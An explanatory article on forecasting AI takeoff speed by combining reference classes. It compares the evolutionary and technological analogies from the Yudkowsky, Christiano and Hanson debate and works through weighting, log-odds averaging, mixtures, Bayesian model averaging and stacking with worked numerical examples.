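# Combining multiple reference classes in forecasting AI takeoff

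## The two analogies and the dispute over which applies

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. Reference class forecasting predicts the new case from the frequency or distribution of outcomes in that set. It is a form of the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases. The inside view means predicting from a detailed account of how the new case works. For everyday planning, the outside view tends to be more accurate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of Christmas shopping. People's estimates of when they will finish are usually far too optimistic, and the estimates get worse as people picture the shopping in more detail. They would predict better by recalling when they finished last year.

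AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, has no past cases, so forecasters have had to borrow cases from elsewhere. The evolutionary analogy compares AI development with the evolution of human intelligence, and people who use it mostly expect a discontinuity, meaning progress far faster than the earlier trend would suggest. The technological analogy compares AI with earlier technologies, and people who use it mostly expect continuous progress. Which analogy applies affects what people should do now. As Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a gradual takeoff would leave time to test slightly weaker systems and bring governments on board, while a sudden one would require safety methods to be finished before the first dangerous system exists.

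### How to recognise a continuous takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes these definitions as common usage. Durations are hard to apply when people disagree about when takeoff begins, and much of the later debate has used an economic test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). On this test, a takeoff is slow, or continuous, if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff is much faster than current growth, which doubles world output about every 25 years.

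A reply to the blog post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. In the year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, total output doubles from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI produced almost nothing and the total was near 1. Output had therefore roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary human growth would complete the doubling, so this takeoff passes Christiano's test, which requires a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans, and output would have grown by only about 12 per cent over the preceding four years, beyond ordinary human growth. That takeoff fails the test even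 though its curve is smooth. The test therefore measures speed as well as smoothness, and a forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would never jump could still lose a bet on it.

Economic output can also lag behind AI's abilities. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so very capable systems could exist while economic growth barely changed. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures ability more directly. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

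### The evolutionary analogy

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains. He notes that humans have about four times the cortical volume of a chimpanzee and six times the prefrontal cortex, yet get far more than four times the real-world return on their intelligence. For hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced somewhat cleverer animals that still lived as animals. Then, within a few million years, one lineage developed language, mathematics and spacecraft. Alexander adds that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee involved about the same fourfold increase in neurons as the step from chimpanzee to human, but changed very little.

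Yudkowsky infers from this that some small changes to a mind's design must bring very large gains. Natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, so if a modest addition to an ape brain opened up so many new domains at once, AI developers may come upon a similar change. They could enlarge their models many times with unremarkable results, then enlarge them once more and get a far more capable system. Alexander tries to estimate how long such a jump would take by scaling the 500 million years since the Cambrian to the history of AI since 1955. The seven million years between the ape ancestor and modern humans then shrink to about one year. The comparison is forced, as he admits. But a gap that short would fail Christiano's test, because a chimpanzee-level AI would probably not double world output.

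The strength of the analogy depends partly on what caused the human advantage. In *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky lists the problem of determining how much of that advantage came from the greater intelligence of individual humans and how much from a one-time gain during the hominid transition. If the one-time gain was the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, AI systems that learn from human writing already have much of it, so they have less room for a similar jump.

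Christiano accepts that the rise of humans was abrupt but denies that it is much evidence about AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls his reasoning the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano argues that evolution improves whatever helps a creature reproduce in its present surroundings. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science or at passing on culture, and evolution doesn't select for a trait because it would greatly benefit distant descendants. Much of the benefit of human intelligence also goes to groups, while selection acts mainly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years, then spread quickly once those abilities began to help apes reproduce. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start and would make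 any easy improvement as soon as they saw it. In Christiano's words, evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", and it can change very fast on others. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to have a sales department, which few real companies do. Its revenue will leap when someone finally opens one.

Yudkowsky answers that the human abilities came as a bundle. Natural selection shaped the brain for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and that same brain turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants without further change. He grants that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality on purpose, but not that it must pass through systems with most of the generality and a tenth of the impact.

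Ngo disputes two of the argument's assumptions. The first is that simple changes would have made apes much better at culture, and that evolution merely neglected them. Ngo gives this a probability of 50 per cent. Culture may instead have been of little use to an animal with an ape's memory and social skills. He cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*, the expected length of a chain of transmission is proportional to 1/(1 − *p*), so raising *p* from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the length. Steady improvement in memory or attention could then produce a sudden rise in the value of culture, and the same rise would have occurred under an optimiser that had been optimising for culture from the start.

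Ngo's confidence falls to 30 per cent for the other assumption, that AI developers will not themselves overlook simple and powerful changes. He points out that the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early versions. An idea that developers find late may also have a larger effect than it would have had earlier, because more computing power may be available by then. Developers also do not optimise directly for usefulness. They train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, which resembles evolution more than Christiano's argument allows.

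One commenter on Ngo's post replied that the optimiser's skill doesn't matter. Even if developers were as blind as evolution, usefulness should rise continuously as long as they kept judging systems by it. Ngo responded with an experiment that nobody can run: breeding monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's view implies that their progress would be much smoother than humans' was. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would look about the same, because the unevenness comes from the space of possible minds rather than from the odd path evolution took through it.

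If Ngo's two probabilities are taken at face value and treated as independent, Christiano's argument has a 15 per cent chance of holding. Ngo nevertheless moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought a rebuttal to a rebuttal to a piece of supporting evidence has little bearing on the original question. This seems right. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, another blog post in reply to Christiano, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It says that evolution moves in small steps, so rapid change under evolution suggests that small changes produced large gains, which is weak evidence for a jump. A commenter on the post thought even this was too strong, because if selection for intelligence began only recently, the record shows quick progress once it began and may contain no jump at all.

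### The technological analogy

The economist Robin Hanson put the other comparison to Yudkowsky in 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's reference class is the past shifts to a permanently faster rate of growth. He counts four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he predicted that another shift was likely within a century and would take a few years at most, after which the economy would grow with a doubling time of between a week and a month.

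Hanson expected fast change, but he rejected the idea that one machine would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He gave this less than a 1 per cent chance, and estimated that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users before they work well. Douglas Engelbart's team, for example, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, had set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. It understood the coming technology better than almost anyone, but lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson put the chance that his own series of economy-wide accelerations would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half. That series includes the rise of humans, which is central to Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump but is one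 of four data points for an economy-wide acceleration in Hanson's reference class.

Christiano argues from how inventions usually develop. Before anyone builds a very good version of something, someone can usually build a slightly worse one, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. His favourite examples are chess engines, computers, ships and world output, which all improved along fairly regular curves. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

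AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) is the main attempt to check whether technology really behaves this way. The researchers looked for inventions with a reputation for abruptness, chose measures of performance for each, and collected historical data. At each new data point they compared actual progress with what the earlier trend predicted, and expressed the difference in years. If a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

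The survey covered 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends contained a discontinuity of at least ten years, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missiles, and an unusually high-temperature superconductor. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times. In AI, the survey found no discontinuity of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018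 or in the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012, though the image data went back only two years.

Because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, they treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound, which favours the continuous view. The frequencies are hard to turn into a forecast for AI, though, because the result depends on whether they are counted by year or by data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which would give a single measure of AI about a 3 per cent chance of one in thirty years. Counted by data point, the rate was 1.4 per cent, or about one in seventy. At that rate, a measure with a new record every three months would be expected to have a large jump in about eighteen years. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was some 400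 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

The jumps that did occur give the other side some support. Grace observes that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this made no difference to the speed of crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough to cross it, when that speed jumped. Yudkowsky expects AI to have thresholds like this range requirement. Ngo doubts that technology in general is the right comparison, since modern AI depends directly on computing power that keeps getting cheaper. He would look at other fields that depend directly on something that keeps getting cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing. That is a third reference class, and there is no obvious reason to consider only three.

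### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's reference class with its own. He lists three signs of it. First, many classes are available and each side has a different favourite. Second, the disputed case differs from the members of any proposed class more than they differ from one another, and those members may not be a natural group or may have been picked because they had the desired outcome. Third, a side uses its class to end the discussion, claiming that things always go that way.

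In Alexander's example, one player argues that AI will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. The other argues that it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The first then compares AI to the computer, an invention that took decades to become useful, and the second compares it to the nuclear bomb, which went in a day from impossible to able to destroy a city. The players soon move on to comparing AI to turtles and tigers.

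The label also has a weakness, which readers pointed out when Yudkowsky set out the three marks. Its definition assumes the comparison is faulty, so anyone who thinks their own comparison is sound will deny that they are playing the game. One reader added that declaring a subject unfit for comparison is also a move in the game. Yudkowsky has tried to avoid the game by reasoning about how AI would improve itself, but as Alexander points out, he still often uses the chimpanzee comparison.

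Forecasters can combine the analogies in several ways. They can weight each reference class by its relevance and blend the forecasts, as the researcher Luke Muehlhauser proposed. In Bayesian model averaging, each weight is the probability that a given model is correct, and forecasters update it on data. In feature-by-feature matching, they judge separately, for each relevant property of AI development, which analogy it resembles. Other forecasters reject combining the analogies. Some would replace both with a causal model, an account of what drives progress and how the drivers interact, because they think neither analogy is a true reference class. Others think each analogy belongs to a worldview whose assumptions support one another, so a forecaster who takes half of each ends up with a view that nobody has reason to believe.

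## The case for weighting several reference classes

Luke Muehlhauser argued for weighting reference classes in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), partly in response to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson about outside views.

### Model combination and adjustment

Muehlhauser drew on a complaint from Yudkowsky and another from Hanson. Besides objecting to reference class tennis, Yudkowsky had complained that outside views give answers that are too precise. He thought nobody should be able to say that the next mode of economic growth will have a doubling time of between a month and a year. Hanson had denied that one analogy is true and all the others false, and he preferred comparisons that a large community of researchers had already found useful on related problems.

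Muehlhauser thought both remarks showed the danger of relying on any single class. Such a forecast is worthless if the class is wrong. It is also too precise, because it accounts for variation within the class but not for the chance that another class fits better. The same problem arises in statistics. According to *Bayesian Model Averaging*, an overview of one way to combine statistical models, analysts typically pick a single model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident.

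In his forecast, Hanson allowed for the chance that his series of economy-wide accelerations would not continue, but that reference class contains no information about what would happen in that case. Weighting several classes could add forecasts for that case from other classes.

People already combine outside views in ordinary life. In Muehlhauser's example, someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city considers online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own record of enjoying Asian food, and gives most weight to whichever has been most reliable. The diner can then adjust the result using inside knowledge. For example, someone who has just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, has good reason to ignore the reviews that evening.

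A more serious example of inside knowledge concerns the speed of computer processors, which rose steadily for decades. An outside view suggested that the trend would continue, because it had already survived several changes of hardware. An inside view, based on energy use and heat, suggested that the trend would fail around 2005, and it broke down in 2004. A researcher whom Muehlhauser later asked to check the industry's own forecasts found the inside view less decisive than this suggests. Engineers had understood the main obstacles well in advance, and industry reports warned of a possible barrier between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop, because nobody knew whether engineers would find a way round the obstacles. The reports kept very optimistic speed targets until 2007. A forecaster with a detailed argument about AI could likewise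 identify a real obstacle or threshold without being able to say how much it will matter, which is a reason to keep most adjustments small.

One reader of the post asked whether combining outside views amounts to taking an inside view, since choosing the classes takes judgement. Another replied that choosing a single favourite class takes just as much judgement. A third suggested fixing the list of classes before asking the question, which would remove some of the arbitrariness. It is too late to do this for AI takeoff, because the people in the debate already know which conclusion each analogy supports.

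The list of reference classes can also be hard to draw up. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record in prediction tournaments, asks how long Kim Jong Un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Closer classes have fewer cases. One would be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member. Manheim sees the same difficulty in forecasting the effects of AI and advises consulting several models. He adds in the comments that weights are better than nothing but that a useful model of the process matters more.

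Muehlhauser also proposed replacing "the outside view" with "an outside view" or "some outside views". Saying "the" favours one reference class and hides the uncertainty about whether it is the right one. It also tends to end discussion, whereas "an outside view" prompts people to ask what the other views are and how much weight each deserves. One reader compared the change to mathematicians' habit of saying "an algebraic closure" to remind themselves that they have made a choice. The change would help most against players of reference class tennis who use their class to end the argument.

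Another reader tried the method on AI. He would have based three quarters of his forecast on Hanson's shifts in economic growth and one quarter on current technical trends, but he admitted he did not know how to combine them in practice. He needed weights he could defend and a rule for applying them.

### Steinhardt's weights

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, published a full set of weights in 2022. He calls his reference classes "anchors", a term he explains in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022). The most obvious anchor for future AI systems is current machine learning, but larger models have often gained abilities that nobody would have predicted by extending earlier trends. Thought experiments, such as asking what a perfect optimiser would do, can draw attention to such changes, though they ignore most of what researchers know about real neural networks.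 Steinhardt thinks people also neglect complex systems, a class that includes brains, organisations, economies and ecosystems.

His weights add up to 10.7. Dividing each by this total gives its share of the whole.

| Anchor | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37.4% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28.0% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 18.7% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 4.7% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 3.7% |
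| Humans | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 0.9% |

Steinhardt chose these weights for predicting what future AI systems will be like, not for forecasting takeoff, and he said that the weights he would really use depend on the question. His list has no entry for the history of technology, so it doesn't show how he would divide a forecast between the two analogies. He was more concerned with the balance between current machine learning and thought experiments. He gives current machine learning twice the weight of thought experiments and would accept the reverse, but he thinks many people implicitly use a ratio of five to one or more, which he considers indefensible in either direction.

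The three broad anchors have 84 per cent of the total weight. Steinhardt gave much less to any single example. In the discussion of *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he explains that humans are a class with "a single data point", while complex systems offer many. The same objection applies to the rise of human intelligence, which happened only once. A forecaster cannot tell from one case how much the outcome would vary if it happened again.

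His course notes on forecasting, *Combining forecasts*, show how the number of cases can affect a reference class's weight. The question was whether Will Smith's memoir, *Will*, would be among Amazon's three best-selling non-fiction books in a particular week. It had ranked first the week before. Of 15 books that had been in the top three, 5 were still there a week later. Of 5 that had been first, only 1 was still in the top three. Two closer-matching classes, which also considered a book's rank one week earlier, contained 4 and 2 books.

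Steinhardt guessed a variance, σ², for how far each class's true rate might differ from the true probability for *Will*. He then added the error from having few cases, which is about *p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1) if a share *p* of the *N* books in a class stayed in the top three. Each class's weight is 1 divided by its total variance. The two-book class was the closest match and had the smallest σ², but its total variance was 0.255, against 0.026 for the class of 15, so it received about a tenth of the weight. The combined forecast was 34 per cent.

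The formula divides by zero when *N* is 1, so a forecaster who wants to include human evolution, which is a single case, has to estimate its uncertainty by judgement.

Overlap between classes is a further problem. Every book that had been first had also been in the top three, so Steinhardt reduced the weight of the narrower class and raised his forecast to 36 per cent. His anchors for AI overlap too, because he describes complex systems as including economies, organisations and biological systems, which all appear again lower on the list.

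The book forecast also shows that careful weighting may achieve little. One of Steinhardt's colleagues noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top and that this one had been especially well received. The colleague put the probability that the book would stay in the top three well above 50 per cent, and it did stay there. Steinhardt concludes that forecasters should treat weighting as a light final step and spend more of their effort looking for new information.

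A reader of the weights for AI raised the more basic objection that a general weight for "humans" may have no clear meaning, because future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions are better, but thought that people already rely on very different weights without saying so, and that listing the weights quickly shows where they disagree.

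### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Forecasters with the same weights can still get different answers, because there is more than one way to take an average. Suppose a jump has a probability of 0.8 on the evolutionary analogy and 0.1 on the technological one, and the forecaster gives evolution a weight of 0.3 and technology 0.7. These numbers are invented. A linear average multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

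0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, and 0.1 means odds of 1/9. The forecaster takes the logarithms of the odds and averages them with the same weights:

0.3 × ln 4 + 0.7 × ln(1/9) = −1.12

This corresponds to odds of about 0.33 and a probability of about 0.25. With equal weights, the method is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

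The results differ much more when one of the probabilities is extreme. If the technological analogy gave a jump only one chance in a thousand, the linear average would fall to 24 per cent and the log-odds average to about 1 per cent. A weight of 0.3 on a probability of 0.8 keeps the linear average at or above 24 per cent whatever the other analogy implies, whereas a sufficiently confident forecast can outweigh the other one in a log-odds average.

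*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (Jaime Sevilla, 2021) recommends log-odds as the usual method for combining the views of people who have each considered all the evidence, but a linear average for models whose assumptions exclude one another. For example, a forecaster might make one estimate of when transformative AI will arrive if it comes from systems like current language models, and another if it comes from emulated brains. Using the linear average here follows from the rules of probability. If exactly one of two assumptions is true, the chance of a jump is the chance of the first assumption times the chance of a jump given that assumption, plus the same product for the second.

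The right rule for combining the two analogies therefore depends on where the 0.8 and the 0.1 came from. If a forecaster believes that either Yudkowsky or Christiano is right about AI but does not know which, the linear average is appropriate and gives 0.31. The weight of 0.3 is then the probability that Yudkowsky is right. If two forecasters have each studied both analogies and settled on 0.8 and 0.1, there is a better case for averaging the log-odds, which gives about 0.25.

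Another post, *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), argues against log-odds in almost every case. Its main objection is that the results can be inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent. Averaging log-odds gives each event 32.5 per cent, so the three add up to only 97.5. Several readers suggested rescaling the numbers to add up to 100, but then the probability of one event depends on which others the experts were asked about.

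In the takeoff example, suppose the forecaster divides "no jump" into a fast continuous takeoff and a slow one. The evolutionary analogy gives each version 0.1, while the technological analogy gives the fast version 0.1 and the slow version 0.8. The probabilities of a jump are still 0.8 and 0.1. But if the forecaster applies the geometric method to all three outcomes and rescales, the combined probability of a jump rises from 24.6 to 26.1 per cent. The linear average stays at 31 per cent however the forecaster divides the other outcomes.

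Log-odds averaging has a good defence in some circumstances. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all followed the same stream of news but stopped at different, unknown times. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to be more confident, so log-odds averaging, which gives confident forecasts more influence, did better. There is little reason to think this holds for the analogies. The more extreme probability comes from whichever analogy someone has extended further, and may reflect no extra information about AI.

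In other cases no average is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that if two experts start from a probability of 50 per cent, and each finds independent evidence that lowers it to 25, someone with both pieces of evidence should go down to 10. If they had started from 10 per cent and each risen to 25, the answer would be 50. A forecaster might similarly treat the two analogies as independent evidence about AI instead of rival accounts of it, and the result would then depend on the starting probability. Starting from an even chance of a jump, the 0.8 and the 0.1 would combine to about 0.31, which happens to match the linear average. Starting from a 10 per cent chance, the combined answer would be 0.8, because the technological analogy would leave the forecaster at 10 per cent and so add nothing.

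Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* that, under common scoring rules, a linear average of forecasts always scores at least as well as those forecasts do on average. One such rule takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If a jump occurs, the combined forecast of 0.31 scores 0.476, while the weighted average of the two separate scores is 0.579. If no jump occurs, the scores are 0.096 and 0.199. The combined forecast does better by about 0.103 either way, which is its expected advantage over picking one analogy at random in proportion to its weight. It still does worse than the right analogy, which would have scored 0.04 if a jump occurred and 0.01 if not. Judging how well averages do against good individual forecasts requires looking at the forecasting record.

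### Why averaging durations misleads

Forecasting how long takeoff will last raises a different problem. Suppose the evolutionary analogy suggests 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, and the technological analogy suggests 10 years. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 5.1 years and the geometric mean is 1.4 years. Neither analogy gives a reason to expect a takeoff of about 5.1 or 1.4 years. A government that planned for 5.1 years would act far too slowly if takeoff lasted ten weeks and might rush unnecessarily if it lasted 10 years.

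The forecaster can avoid this by averaging the two distributions' probabilities at each duration, which produces a mixture. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan describe sampling from a mixture by picking one forecast at random and then drawing a duration from it. They warn against drawing a duration from each forecast and averaging them, which would bring back the misleading middle value.

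Epidemiologists face the same choice when they combine models of an outbreak. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare two bell-shaped forecasts of the number of cases, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The mixture of the two has a peak at each centre. Quantile averaging instead averages the two medians, the two 90th percentiles, and so on for every percentile. This produces a single bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The mixture's standard deviation is larger, about 12.7, because it also includes the disagreement between the forecasts.

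Howerton and colleagues recommend quantile averaging if the forecasts are noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, so that their disagreement is error that should cancel out, and a mixture if the forecasts describe alternative futures. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, treat each weight in a mixture as the probability that the corresponding forecast is the true one. The two analogies fit the description of alternative futures much better, because ten weeks and ten years are too far apart to be two rough measurements of the same thing.

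An example with invented numbers shows how much the method of combining forecasts matters. Suppose the evolutionary forecast has a median of 0.2 years, with a 90 per cent chance that takeoff's length is within a factor of three of that, and the technological forecast has the same relative spread around 10 years. If both are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, an equal mixture gives only about a 2 per cent chance that takeoff will last between one and three years. Averaging the quantiles on that scale gives a 57 per cent chance. Averaging the ends of the two 90 per cent ranges in years gives a range of 1.7 to 15.3 years, which excludes the whole evolutionary range.

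Reducing a mixture to one number can still mislead. The mean falls in the gap between the peaks, and the median can shift a lot when the weights change slightly. In this example, lowering the weight on evolution from 55 to 45 per cent moves the median from about six months to about four years. Only the heights of the peaks change much, so a forecaster would do better to report both peaks with their weights.

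Howerton and colleagues note that a mixture of different forecasts will be too uncertain if each forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it implies. The extra uncertainty helps when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Yudkowsky's complaint was that forecasters who rely on one reference class claim to know too much, so a mixture that errs towards uncertainty is probably the safer choice for takeoff.

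### Bayesian model averaging, model combination and stacking

Treating a weight as the probability that a model is true leads to Bayesian model averaging. The forecaster gives each model a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that model, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For models *h*, data *D* and a future outcome *y*, the forecast is

P(*y* | *D*) = Σ P(*y* | *h*) P(*h* | *D*), where P(*h* | *D*) is proportional to P(*h*) P(*D* | *h*)

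Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one model on the list generated the data. Its weights express uncertainty about which one, and that uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls it "soft model selection" for this reason. He gives the example of three overlapping circles and a set of points, where a point belongs to a category if it lies inside at least two of the circles. Each circle serves as a model that assigns the points inside it to the category, so a majority vote among the three is always correct. Bayesian model averaging becomes less accurate as it receives more data, because one circle fits slightly better than the others and eventually gets all the weight. Minka adds that this would happen even if the error rates of two models were 20 per cent and 19.99 per cent.

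The same could happen with the analogies. Suppose forecasters have followed twenty AI abilities and six of them jumped. Suppose also that each ability had a 0.8 chance of jumping on the evolutionary analogy and 0.1 on the technological one, independently of the rest. Six jumps in twenty fits both analogies poorly, but it fits evolution much worse, so Bayesian model averaging that started with a weight of 0.3 on evolution would end with a weight below one in a thousand. It would then give the next ability a 10 per cent chance of jumping, even though 30 per cent had jumped so far.

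Bayesian model combination drops the assumption that one model is right. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) applies the same calculation to different ways of weighting the models, such as "half evolution, half technology" or "a quarter evolution, three quarters technology". The combination that best predicts the data becomes the most probable. With six jumps in twenty, the best weight on evolution is about 0.29, which gives the next ability a 30 per cent chance of being a jump. Muehlhauser had this work in mind when he wrote "model combination" instead of "model averaging".

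Monteith and colleagues tested the idea on 50 datasets in which a program had to sort cases into categories. They trained ten decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it, and tried 59,049 ways of weighting the trees' votes. Model combination was right 83.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 82.4 per cent for a single tree and 81.6 per cent for Bayesian model averaging. Averaging did badly because it exaggerates small differences in accuracy. On 100 cases, it gives a tree with 95 per cent accuracy 17 times the weight of one with 94 per cent.

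Four of the 50 sets account for about two thirds of the average gap between Bayesian model averaging and combination. On one of them, Bayesian model averaging was right only 31 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for combination. On many of the other sets, the two methods were close. The experiment is good evidence that Bayesian model averaging can fail badly when no model on the list is right, but not that it usually does.

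Model averaging and model combination give the same takeoff forecast until the forecaster updates the weights on new evidence. If a forecaster is unsure how to weight the analogies but expects the best weight on evolution to be 0.3, both methods give a jump a probability of 0.31. Once there is evidence to update on, a forecaster who thinks AI may jump in some abilities and progress smoothly in others should not use model averaging, because it assumes that one analogy is right about every ability.

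Stacking chooses the weights that would have produced the best predictions, without estimating how probable each model is. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) describes the procedure. The forecaster leaves out one observation, has each model predict it from the rest, and repeats this for every observation. The final weights are those whose combined predictions score best on the observations left out. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) explains that statisticians first intended stacking for cases where the true model is on the list, then extended it to cases where it is not. In the latter cases, predictions may improve if the weights must be positive but need not add up to one.

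Stacking also deals with near-duplicates. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao and colleagues, 2017) considers eight candidate models, none of them true, and adds a second copy of one. In theory this leaves the stacked forecast unchanged, because the copy makes no new combination possible. But Bayesian model averaging may give the duplicated model extra weight, which can distort the forecast. In the earlier example, giving evolution and technology equal weight puts the probability of a jump at 45 per cent. Splitting technology into ships, aircraft and computers, keeping each at 0.1, and weighting all four classes equally would lower it to 27.5 per cent. A player of reference class tennis could therefore shift the forecast by listing more versions of the same comparison.

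Stacking needs a record of outcomes to score predictions against, and nobody has observed an AI takeoff. A forecaster could fit the weights to smaller events, such as past jumps in particular AI abilities, but would have to assume that the same weights work for takeoff.

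## The case for matching AI to each analogy feature by feature

Weighting gives each analogy a single number, and the reader who objected to Steinhardt's list thought such numbers had no clear meaning. For example, AI developers differ from evolution because they aim to make useful products, but they resemble it because they produce minds whose inner workings they did not design in detail. A weight of 0.3 on evolution doesn't show which of these facts, if either, matters for a jump. Feature-by-feature matching replaces the overall weight with a smaller judgement about each property of AI development that could affect takeoff.

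### A catalogue of analogies and disanalogies

A 2021 survey on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the takeoff debate, lists seven ways AI resembles evolution and seven ways it differs. Each comparison has a score out of five for certainty that it belongs on that side. The survey sorts the comparisons into three levels. The outer algorithm is the process that searches for a mind, such as evolution trying out brains or researchers trying out AI designs. The inner algorithm is what the search finds, such as the human brain. Effects are observed results, such as a level of ability, regardless of what produced them.

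| Comparison | Content | Certainty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analogies** | | | |
| Timescales | Human intelligence rose quickly after a long history, and AI may too | 4 | Effects |
| Necessary computation | Evolution's total, about 10⁴¹ operations, is an upper bound for AI | 4 | Inner, outer |
| Cumulative culture | Individual learning can pay off suddenly once social learning begins | 3 | Outer, effects |
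| Intelligence is findable | Blind evolution found it, so researchers can | 4 | Outer |
| Thresholds | A small change past a critical point can have a large effect | 4 | Outer, effects |
| Number of neurons | Size is a rough guide to ability | 4 | Inner |
| Structure | Brains and AI systems both have specialised parts | 2 | Inner, outer |
| **Disanalogies** | | | |
| Training environment | Nature supplies one, developers design the other | 2 | Inner |
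| Order of learning | Language came late in evolution and early in AI | 1 | Inner |
| Objectives | Survival takes many skills, AI training targets specific tasks | 3 | Inner, outer |
| Selection pressures | They change in evolution, while developers always want usefulness | 4 | Outer |
| Data | Organisms gather it by acting, AI runs short of labelled data | 2 | Inner |
| Energy | A brain runs on about 20 watts, AI training needs far more | 3 | Inner |
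| Drivers of an intelligence explosion | AI could copy itself and rewrite its own code | 5 | Inner, outer |

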